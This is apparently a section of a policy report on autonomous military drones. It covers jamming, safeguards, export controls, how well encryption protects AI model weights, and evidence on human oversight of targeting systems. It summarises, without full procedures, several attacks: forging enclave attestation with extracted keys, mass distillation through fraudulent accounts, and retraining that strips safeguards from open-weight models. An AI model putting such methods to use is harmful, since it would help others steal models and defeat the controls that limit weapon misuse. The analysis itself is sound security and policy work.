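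The objection that the technology has spread also applies only to people who convert civilian technology to military use, so it doesn't justify an army buying drones that its own pilots cannot call off.

### Jamming, speed and the price of a hit

Commanders worry more about losing to an enemy with fewer rules. Radio control is weakest where the attack happens, because a signal fades with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot of the example drone is attacking a truck 5 kilometres away, and the truck carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. With 1 kilometre to go, the drone is four times as far from the pilot as from the jammer, so the jammer's signal is 16 times as strong as the pilot's. With 200 metres to go, it is 576 times as strong. Hills and trees may also block the video as the drone descends. An onboard computer can guide the drone to the truck without the pilot's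 signal or the video link.

It also reacts faster. If the video arrives a tenth of a second late and the pilot takes a quarter of a second to respond, a truck crossing at 15 metres a second has moved more than 5 metres, roughly its own length.

Speed matters before the final approach too. Russian drone crews use a program called Glaz to mark a target in the video with one click, and a companion program, Groza, calculates how to aim the artillery. CSIS found that the programs cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. If a second person needs two minutes to approve the target, that adds little to a two-hour process but makes a four-minute one 50% longer.

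The pressure is greater than the prices in the 2024 proposal suggest. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis described cheap drones as a complement to artillery, because a heavy shell has the destructive power of dozens of them. A year later Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's drone forces, said drones carried out up to 80 percent of fire missions. He had an interest in promoting his own branch, but even a much lower share would be a large change.

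A drone's hit rate matters more than its price. The midpoints of Bondar's 2025 estimates are 15 percent with manual flying and 75 percent with AI guidance. At those rates, an army could spend up to $1,600 extra per drone on the guidance module before the cost per hit exceeded that of manual flying, roughly $2,700. Few commanders would give up AI guidance because a regulator required a live radio link.

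Some builders have already removed the control link between drone and operator. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) cites Ukrainian analysts who reported that intercepted Russian V2U drones had a computer able to run recognition software but no components for operator control. The V2U seemed to choose its own targets and to coordinate with others using visual markings. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to a drone that chose its targets without an operator.

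Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, conceded that full autonomy probably offers too decisive an advantage for military powers to ignore, according to the essay in The National Interest. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that these incentives will remove humans from targeting entirely, but a general could read that warning as a reason to adopt full autonomy first.

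Opponents also argue that these safeguards would further delay Western armies, which are already slow to adopt new technology. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks to adoption, using autonomous drones as a case study. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, from the US Army War College's press, contrasts "compliance-optimized" Western procurement with the choices that scarcity forces on adversaries, and concludes that the adversaries' weapons are more lethal. Its evidence includes Russia's roughly 2,800 strikes with the Lancet drone by mid-2024. These strikes show that Russia fielded a useful weapon in quantity, but not that an abort command or a parts list would have prevented Russia from doing so.

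### Which safeguards cost hits

The best reply is to distinguish safeguards that only raise a weapon's price from those that lower its hit rate. Suppose secure key storage and a flight log add $50 to the price of the example drone, and its AI guidance still works. At a 75 percent hit rate, each hit then costs $600 instead of about $530. A rule that made the drone turn back whenever it lost its radio link could push the cost per hit towards $2,700. Armies have good reason to resist that rule, but much less reason to resist logs, time limits or signed models.

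A drone can also resist jamming without relying on computers, by trailing a thin optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands and video and that jammers cannot reach. T2COM mentions fibre-optic drones with a range of 50 kilometres. The spool adds weight and the fibre can snag or break, but the pilot keeps control until impact.

Missing safeguards can also be a handicap. Russian troops widely used AlpineQuest, a commercial map app for hikers, to plan routes and mark artillery positions. In early 2025, a tampered version circulated among them and secretly sent out their locations, contacts and files. Checking the publisher's signature would probably have exposed it. Drone makers on the other side also lost sensitive data. Anthropic describes hackers with apparent links to Russian state espionage who stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, spent several days taking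 it apart, and recovered its design, suppliers and hardware bill of materials.

None of this addresses Kendall's point about speed. If one side's drones choose among targets in a fraction of a second and the other side's wait for a pilot to decide, the second side is at a disadvantage, at least if the faster drones choose well. An army could accept that disadvantage for legal or moral reasons, but only a rule that binds both sides would remove it, and the Geneva talks have produced no such rule.

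### A permit to publish

Besides safeguards inside products, De Luca-Baratta and Curtis proposed an executive order that would require federally funded researchers to ask the export-control bureau for a waiver before sharing code for algorithms with "potential combat applications".

YOLO shows how hard the bureau's job would be. Researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere released the first version in 2015 as a fast way to recognise everyday objects, such as dogs and bicycles, in photographs. It could have been adapted for combat from the start, but so could almost any software that recognises objects. An official who refused a waiver would have withheld a tool that people now use for traffic counts and medical images, while one who granted it would have helped Svod. Joseph Redmon, the lead researcher, left the field in 2020 because of its military uses and the threat to privacy.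 Developers outside the United States, whom the order would not have covered, wrote several of the later versions.

The word "sharing" would also cause problems. A doctoral student might need permission to send code to a co-author at another university. Programmers change their code daily, so the bureau would have to decide whether each new version needs a new waiver. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites a count of nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier. If one in a hundred needed a waiver, the bureau would receive about 1,500 applications, which it could perhaps handle. If each of those projects released a monthly update that needed its own waiver, the bureau would receive about 18,000 a year.

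A narrower order would be more defensible if it covered only the swarm algorithms that the essay in The National Interest described as most worrying, set a deadline for each decision and required written reasons for a refusal. Such an order would spare most researchers. The requirement for written reasons would matter in practice. In June 2026 the US government blocked exports of two Anthropic models, then let the company share one of them, Mythos 5, with more than 100 approved companies. The Next Web (2026) reported at the time that the other, Fable 5, remained blocked and that the government had not explained why.

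### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to control widely useful code before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Companies could get approval fairly easily for mass-market software with keys of at most 40 bits. The web browser Netscape therefore came in two versions, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for most foreigners. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found such a key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

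The rules covered source code as well as finished products. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. *Restricting dangerous research* recounts that officials told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

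The ruling protected only Bernstein and his program, and the controls on encryption code stayed in force for others, so the LessWrong history overstates the ruling when it concludes that the government could no longer enforce them. An appeals court panel agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never decided it. Another judge had sided with the government in 1996, when the engineer Philip Karn challenged a rule that let him export a book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code. In 2000, in a third case, brought by the law professor Peter Junger, an appeals court confirmed that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the export rules violated the First Amendment.

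By then the government had given up most of the controls for practical reasons. Code crossed borders easily. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. Foreign companies sold encryption that American companies were not allowed to export, and a 1999 study at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American software companies lobbied hard against the controls to avoid losing those customers. From January 2000, companies could export consumer encryption of any strength after a single technical review, and programmers could put source code online if they notified the government.

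Limits on AI code face the same problem as the earlier export rules on encryption, because AI code crosses borders just as easily and has many foreign suppliers. The weak keys permitted for export also remained a security risk long after those rules had gone. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using these keys, because programmers had never removed the option.

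Supporters of the waiver can point to two differences from the limits on encryption. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so limiting it harmed ordinary customers, whereas few civilians need software that steers an explosive into a truck. The government also has more freedom to attach conditions to its own grants and contracts than to restrict everyone's speech. The encryption controls arguably had some success, since for several years many foreigners used weak encryption simply because it came with their browser. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis wanted such a delay. But a delay that depends on most people accepting the default works poorly against armies, which have a strong motive to look for something better.

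### What compliance costs

Even without limits on publishing, small firms would find mandatory safeguards harder to afford than large ones. Boulanin and colleagues reported that smaller AI companies felt less equipped. Their summary gives no figures, but official estimates for comparable rules give a rough idea of the cost.

The Pentagon has been phasing in cybersecurity certification for its contractors since November 2025. In 2024 it estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level, with the yearly paperwork, would cost a small firm nearly $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. The estimate excludes the security measures themselves, which the Pentagon assumed contractors already had. A small firm that sells 1,000 drones a year at $400 each would pay about $35 per drone, almost 9 percent of the price, while a larger one that sells 100,000 a year would pay about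 40 cents per drone.

The European Commission made a similar estimate for the AI Act in 2021. It expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Human oversight would cost the system's user another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These are modest sums, but a company without a quality-management system would first have to set one up, which a study for the Commission estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000. That expense would probably fall mainly on start-ups, since established defence companies already have such systems.

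Boulanin and colleagues nevertheless favour government intervention. They describe managing AI risks as a collective action problem, because a firm that spends money on safeguards can lose business to one that does not. Common minimum standards would protect the careful firm. They also want governments to fund and advise smaller companies and to build public testing facilities. Regulators could also shift some of the work to larger suppliers. If the maker of the guidance module builds in the log, the time limit and the signature check, the workshops that buy the module do not have to develop their own.

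Delaying the safeguards until mass production may help more than granting exemptions. Russia's Molniya drone began with civilian engineers and volunteers at what CSIS calls the "garage" level, and the state paid for standardisation and mass production only after the design had worked in combat. A government that buys drones this way could allow the first fifty prototypes without the safeguards and require them in the contract for the next ten thousand, when it is paying for a redesign anyway.

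## Does encryption hold when others have the device or the model?

Nobody has publicly broken AES-256, so an enemy who wants an encrypted model has to get around the cipher. How hard that is depends on what the enemy already has, such as the machine that runs the model, the model's answers, or weights that the developer published. Some armies have also left encryption off, so their enemies did not need to get around it.

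### A server on the attacker's bench

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in *TEE.fail* that they could defeat the protected enclaves on current Intel and AMD server chips. They put the cost of their second-hand equipment at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. The attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. From fully updated Intel machines, they extracted the secret keys that prove an enclave is genuine. On AMD's newest chips, they recovered a signing key from a program inside the protected area.

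The Intel result undermines attestation as well as secrecy. A key server releases the key to the weights after checking a chip's signed statement. Someone who has extracted a signing key can produce that statement on any computer, even one with no enclave. Chuang and colleagues similarly passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work without protection. A thief who has copied an encrypted file of weights therefore may not have to touch the owner's machines. The thief can buy a server of the same type, extract its signing key and request the key to the weights while posing as an approved enclave. A key server that accepts only individually listed chips would reject the request.

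Two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail and worked on servers with an older type of memory. The equipment for Battering RAM cost about $50. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

The chip makers did not promise a fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its enclaves are not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no update could change the memory encryption in its current chips, so the weakness will probably remain for as long as the servers are in use.

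Enclaves are vulnerable to physical attack partly because designers have favoured speed and memory capacity. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers have moved towards enclaves with very low overhead, even where that meant giving up resistance to physical attack. Intel's earlier enclaves resisted such attacks better but could encrypt only 512 megabytes of memory, far too little for a large language model. The newer ones can encrypt a terabyte. This trade-off probably partly explains the small speed losses that Asad and Grunseid measured.

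Intel advises anyone who relies on an enclave to find out how the machine is physically protected. Enclaves and guards together work reasonably well in a data centre, because the enclave stops a remote hacker who has taken over the operating system and the guards stop a visitor with $1,000 of equipment. Researchers still rely on separate physical protection. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting facts about large models, leaves physical attacks out of scope.

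The combination of encryption and physical security fails when the guards work for the customer the supplier wants to restrain. Suppose a supplier installs an encrypted model in a defence ministry's own data centre and keeps control of the key server. The ministry's technicians have unlimited physical access to the servers, so the encryption holds only if the ministry chooses not to attack it. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a chip is in a secure location before trusting it, much like the location checks in the Chip Security Act. Such a check would detect a stolen server that had been moved elsewhere, but the ministry's servers would pass because they would be where the contract requires.

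### A drone in the enemy's workshop

A captured drone has no guards, and its computer is usually simpler than a server. Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots and cameras, is common in drones. Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding one in the V2U, the Russian drone that seemed to choose its own targets. The security company ONEKEY found that someone with physical access to a Jetson could recover the key that protected its stored files. The company judged Nvidia's overall design sound, but a mistake in one start-up program was enough to defeat it. ONEKEY said that makers of drones, among other products, should take physical access seriously.

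Nvidia has fixed the flaw, but the fix helps only drones that receive it before they are lost. A captured drone keeps its old software, so its captor can wait for someone to discover another flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a Jetson flaw that also requires physical access. An attack that works on one drone will usually work on every other drone with the same software, so the captor can practise on damaged ones.

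Attackers may not need a software flaw either. *BarraCUDA*, a 2025 paper cited in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), reports recovering weights from image-recognition networks while they ran on a Jetson, which is close to the example drone's situation. The 2026 paper reports recovering users' questions and the models' answers from language models on small devices.

*Tessera* (2026) proposes a hardware design in which the weights stay encrypted in a small device's main memory and the key never enters that memory, so someone who copies the memory gets nothing readable. Its security analysis covers four classes of attack, but not the kind of leak that *BarraCUDA* exploits.

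For an army using today's parts, the most important decision is where the key is when the drone comes down.

| State of the captured drone | Where the key is | What the captor can get |
|---|---|---|
| No power; the crew loaded the key before take-off | Gone, if the memory holding it was wiped | An unreadable file |
| No power; the drone can start by itself | In the drone's protected storage | The weights, if the captor finds a flaw like ONEKEY's |
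| Still powered and running | In the enclave | Possibly the weights, and in any case the model's answers |

The first arrangement is strong even against a well-equipped laboratory, but it is the most trouble for the crew. The second is convenient but protects the model only until someone finds a way in, so an army that chooses it should assume the enemy will eventually get the weights.

### Only the answers

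An enclave has to release a model's answers for the model to be useful. In an earlier example, a chip multiplied a pixel's brightness of 120 by a secret weight of 0.7 and got 84. Anyone who sees both the brightness and the result can divide 84 by 120 to find the weight, however well the chip protects it.

A real network mixes millions or billions of weights into each answer, so recovering them this way is much harder, though parts can leak. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models for under $20 through ordinary paid access. Companies then restricted what their interfaces returned.

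Someone copying a model rarely needs its actual weights. They can also extract the model by distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers. The copy has different weights and may have a different structure, but it acquires much of the original's ability. Encryption cannot prevent this, because distillation uses only the answers that the model's owner intentionally sends out.

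Someone who captures a drone that still runs can also show it pictures of trucks, record its answers and use them to train a copy of its model. The copy can learn more from scores such as "truck 0.55, ambulance 0.40" than from the label "truck" alone, so showing uncertainty to help the pilot also helps the captor. Designers should probably still show the scores, since a pilot's mistake can kill someone and the enemy can train a truck detector without the drone.

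DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model gives a good measure of how well distillation works. DeepSeek trained a smaller open model, Alibaba's Qwen-32B, on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had written. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved 47 percent. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full written reasoning. Outsiders who query American models usually see only a summary, so they learn less from each answer and need more answers.

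Outsiders seem able to get more from a model by spreading their queries across many accounts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had drawn over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. RAND recommends limiting queries per account, among other measures, but a limit tight enough to catch this would also frustrate many honest customers.

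On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

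The Chinese officials are right that distillation is standard practice. American laboratories distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and no law forbids distillation as such. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors, and opening thousands of accounts under false names is hard to defend as normal research. The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody outside the companies can settle this, because doing so would require retraining the same models without answers from American models.

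Several of the accused companies publish their weights, which matters for military misuse. Russian developers build command software on Alibaba's Qwen. If Qwen learned partly from American models, then an unknown share of the ability that American companies protect with encryption has reached Russian officers without anyone stealing a file.

The defences against distillation are identity checks, usage limits, shorter displays of the model's reasoning, and software that looks for related questions sent from many accounts. Nearly all require the supplier to monitor its customers, and enclaves can make that harder.

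### Weights that anyone can download

A developer who publishes weights wants strangers to run them, so if the developer encrypted the file, they would have to publish the key as well.

Licences are a poor substitute for encryption. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used them. Built-in refusals are also easy to remove, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model at little cost. Users sometimes weaken the refusals by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

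Developers who release a model's weights cannot keep the model secret, so researchers have tried to make it hard to repurpose. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, and adjusts the weights so that the attacker gains as little as possible. The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B and tested the model with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 percent. The unprotected model scored about 70 percent. After a range of retraining attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long, the protected model averaged about 31 percent. Its score on a test of general knowledge also fell from about 67 to 55 percent, a large loss for a model meant to attract users.

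*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) repeated the tests and found that small changes in how the attacker retrained the model could undo the protection. Once the weights are released, an army's engineers can keep trying attacks that the developers did not test.

Filtering the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of some models, which added less than one percent to the computation. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining on the kind of text that had been removed. Filtering probably works better because the model never learns the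 dangerous material, whereas TAR hides what a model already knows.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone includes with a question, such as a pasted scientific paper. And 300 million tokens, about a couple of thousand books, is only about 0.05 percent of the models' original training data, so a state laboratory could assemble more.

Filtering suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is in a fairly small number of specialised documents. A drone's recognition model has no such collection to remove, because the ability that makes it dangerous, finding a truck in a picture, is also what a traffic engineer wants from it. A developer could leave out every photograph of a tank, but the workshop that builds the example drone adds its own 40,000 combat images. Filtering has much the same problem with language models that write flight software, since guiding a drone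 into a vehicle relies on control engineering that robotics students learn.

*SOPHON* (Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to make a published image model resist retraining for chosen purposes while remaining useful for others. In tests on six model designs and seven restricted subjects, retraining a protected model took about as much effort as training a new one from scratch, or more. This would be a serious obstacle with a language model that cost $78 million. But a small truck detector can be trained from scratch on a single graphics card, so the protection would delay someone converting it by perhaps a few days, and they could avoid even that by downloading one of the many unprotected models.

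### Video without a key

In December 2009, The Wall Street Journal reported that insurgents in Iraq had been watching live video from American Predator drones, using ordinary satellite-receiving equipment and a program that sold for as little as $26. American troops found recorded drone video on a captured militant's laptop in late 2008, and on more laptops the following year. Officials said there was no evidence that the militants had been able to steer the drones. But anyone watching the video can tell which roads and houses the Americans are watching and when to leave them.

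The Pentagon had known about the unencrypted link since the Bosnia campaign in the 1990s. According to the newspaper, officials assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it. Adding encryption would also have meant replacing parts throughout an ageing network, including the receivers that let troops on the ground watch the video. Each receiver and each allied unit that shared the video would have needed a key. Although strong encryption was cheap by then, distributing the keys was still expensive, and a soldier without the right key would have been unable to watch the video when it mattered.

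Repairs were slow, even though the aircraft cost millions of dollars each. In 2012 Wired reported that only 30 to 50 percent of Predators and the larger Reapers had fully encrypted transmissions, and that the Air Force expected to finish the work in 2014.

Makers of $400 drones have also left video unencrypted. Many FPV drones in Ukraine send plain analogue video, and crews on both sides watch the other's pictures with cheap receivers. Besides being cheaper, analogue video reaches the pilot with very little delay, and it becomes snowy as the signal weakens, whereas a digital picture may freeze or vanish. A pilot whose drone will hit a truck within minutes may sensibly prefer a picture the enemy can see to one that might disappear. Encryption matters more for a reconnaissance drone that returns to the same launch site every day, because its video could show the enemy where that site is.

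### Old keys in old equipment

Encryption can also become too weak even if nobody switches it off. Many devices use RSA, a system of paired keys, to check the maker's signature on a software update before installing it. An attacker who could forge the signature could install altered software, including a drone model that ignores trucks. RSA is secure only while it is impractical to factor a very large number into its two primes. Older equipment often uses numbers of 1,024 bits, or about 300 digits.

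In September 2026, researchers forged a 1,024-bit RSA signature using 1,380 core-years of computing spread over five months (Schneier, 2026, *Entries Tagged "RSA"*). A core-year is the work one processor core does in a year. Two AI agents at Google DeepMind, guided by human cryptographers, then repeated the computation in just over three days, using 391 core-years (Antipov, 2026, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*). Most of the gain came from better code and organisation. At an assumed two cents per core-hour, the second computation would cost roughly $70,000.

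Access is a bigger obstacle than money, because the attacker has to get the signing device to answer about four billion chosen requests, which would take 46 days at a thousand per second. DeepMind used a simulated device and a test key. Its second result is a method for breaking many 1,024-bit keys together, which would make each additional key about 30 times cheaper to break than with earlier bulk methods, according to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report. That figure is a calculation, and nobody has yet run the method. It would be more useful against a whole fleet of old radios than against a single target. Neither result threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more.

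Owners of old equipment should therefore replace 1,024-bit keys, which US standards have long barred for new signatures. If the maker fixed the key length in the chip, however, no software update can change it, and the army has to buy new hardware or keep the device away from anyone who could send it an update.

Today's purchases could end up in the same position. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to encryption that should withstand quantum computers, and warned that if they didn't buy it now, they could have to replace hardware later at high cost. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. The replacements are also open to doubt. Days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published theoretical work by an AI model that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices,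 the mathematics behind some of the new standards. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics used for encryption, but no immediate threat to the public (Associated Press, *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the*, 2026).

The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they are able to. This is less of a threat to drone data than to diplomatic messages, because video of a truck is worthless within days and a recognition model within perhaps a year. Forged signatures are the greater worry, because a drone or radio that accepts forged updates stays vulnerable for as long as the army uses it.

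## Do human overseers catch the machine's errors?

Human oversight protects people only if the overseer notices when the machine is wrong. Researchers can test this in experiments because they choose which advice is false. Real attacks show how people behave under pressure, but investigators have to work out what those people saw and knew. An overseer can accept bad advice out of automation bias or reject good advice out of algorithm aversion.

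### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's from features such as tail shape. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then saw ten aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features hidden. In most of these rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their first answer or switch. The study randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been thoroughly tested or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

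Participants switched to the AI's answer after 23 percent of its recommendations. The study combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. People with the lowest score switched about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a modest score and fell to 16 percent among those with the highest.

These rates include switches to the right answer, so deferring was not always a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested system. The study is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about how often a competent overseer misses the AI's errors.

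Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) came closer to answering that question. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could settle the answer. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9 percent. But the AI's advice was correct in many of these rounds. When it was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

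Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested (8.5 versus 4.6 percent), while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' better judgment, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. The researchers adjusted for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

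Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion by far the bigger problem. The figure is probably much too high, because they counted cadets as rejecting advice whenever they did not switch, and they seem to have included rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the correct advice. The analysis has 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 expected if those rounds were not excluded, given 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice.

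About half the advice in these experiments was wrong, but overseers of a good system rarely meet an error, and rare errors are harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. A more accurate model can thus make its overseer less alert, but it is still worth having because fewer errors are missed in total. At the rates Wolfe found, a reviewer of 1,000 pictures would miss 35 tools if half the pictures contained one, and 3 if one in a hundred did.

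Other experiments found far more deference than the one at West Point. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had 558 people play drone operators who briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants reversed their decision in well over half the cases where it disagreed. Doctors also seem susceptible. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had training in AI used a language model to help diagnose written cases. Those given correct advice scored about 85 percent, compared with about 73 percent for those given wrong advice in half the cases.

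The difference may be due to what people could check. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft and could see enough of the picture to compare the two, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image that was no longer shown. The pilot of the example drone is somewhere in between, because the pilot has a live picture but it may be too blurred to tell a truck from an ambulance.

### The Patriot crews

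On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing its two crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working. On April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Official investigations have established most of these facts.

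People were involved in both decisions, but they had very little information. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute and a screen that showed a symbol with a label. Their battery had no direct data link to its headquarters, so nobody with better information could contradict the label. In the second case, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers readied while the system was set to fire automatically, and it fired. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of relying on the automatic settings.

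Enemy missiles were also very rare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each one. If the software had recognised every real missile and mistaken just one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, about half its missile alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. A third soldier looking at the same label could not have told which alarms were false without data from another radar or a working identification signal.

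### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The evidence on Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, is much weaker. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said a check of a sample had found about 10 percent of its identifications wrong, and that reviewers often spent some 20 seconds on a person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army denied this. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

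Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that decisions were made within seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

In both accounts, a person reviewed the software's output before a strike, but the accounts differ on what that person examined. More time and a proper file would have saved lives if the officers are right, but if Kahn and colleagues are right, a more attentive reviewer would have changed less, because the reviewer was applying a rule that tolerated errors. At a 10 percent error rate, a list of 37,000 names includes about 3,700 people marked by mistake. Only a commander who set a stricter threshold could have reduced that number much.

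### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes the strike as still the deadliest reported in the war four months later.

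Satellite pictures reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that the school was fenced off from a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards between 2013 and 2016. The school also gained three public entrances and a painted sports field. Yet people briefed on the preliminary findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building a military target when the agency passed the data to Central Command, which ran the US campaign.

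The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Its commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes. The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reports that he also told Congress the investigation was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site. But the initial military review pointed to US responsibility within a week, according to sources in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

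In the most serious allegation, anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of them said the reason was "expediency". A Xinhua summary of the story, 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, adds that both target databases required an update before anyone used the information. Under pressure to deliver targets quickly, analysts updated the intelligence on missile launchers and aircraft first, and the intelligence on some less urgent sites was ten years old when the war began. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the Minab site years earlier, but that the relevant computer systems were not connected.

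AI's part in the strike is uncertain. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence and helping commanders choose targets. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and, according to The Decoder, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence shows that it suggested the school. The known error was an old label in a database, which would have misled a human planner working without AI just as easily. Maven may have contributed mainly by letting commanders strike faster than analysts could update the labels.

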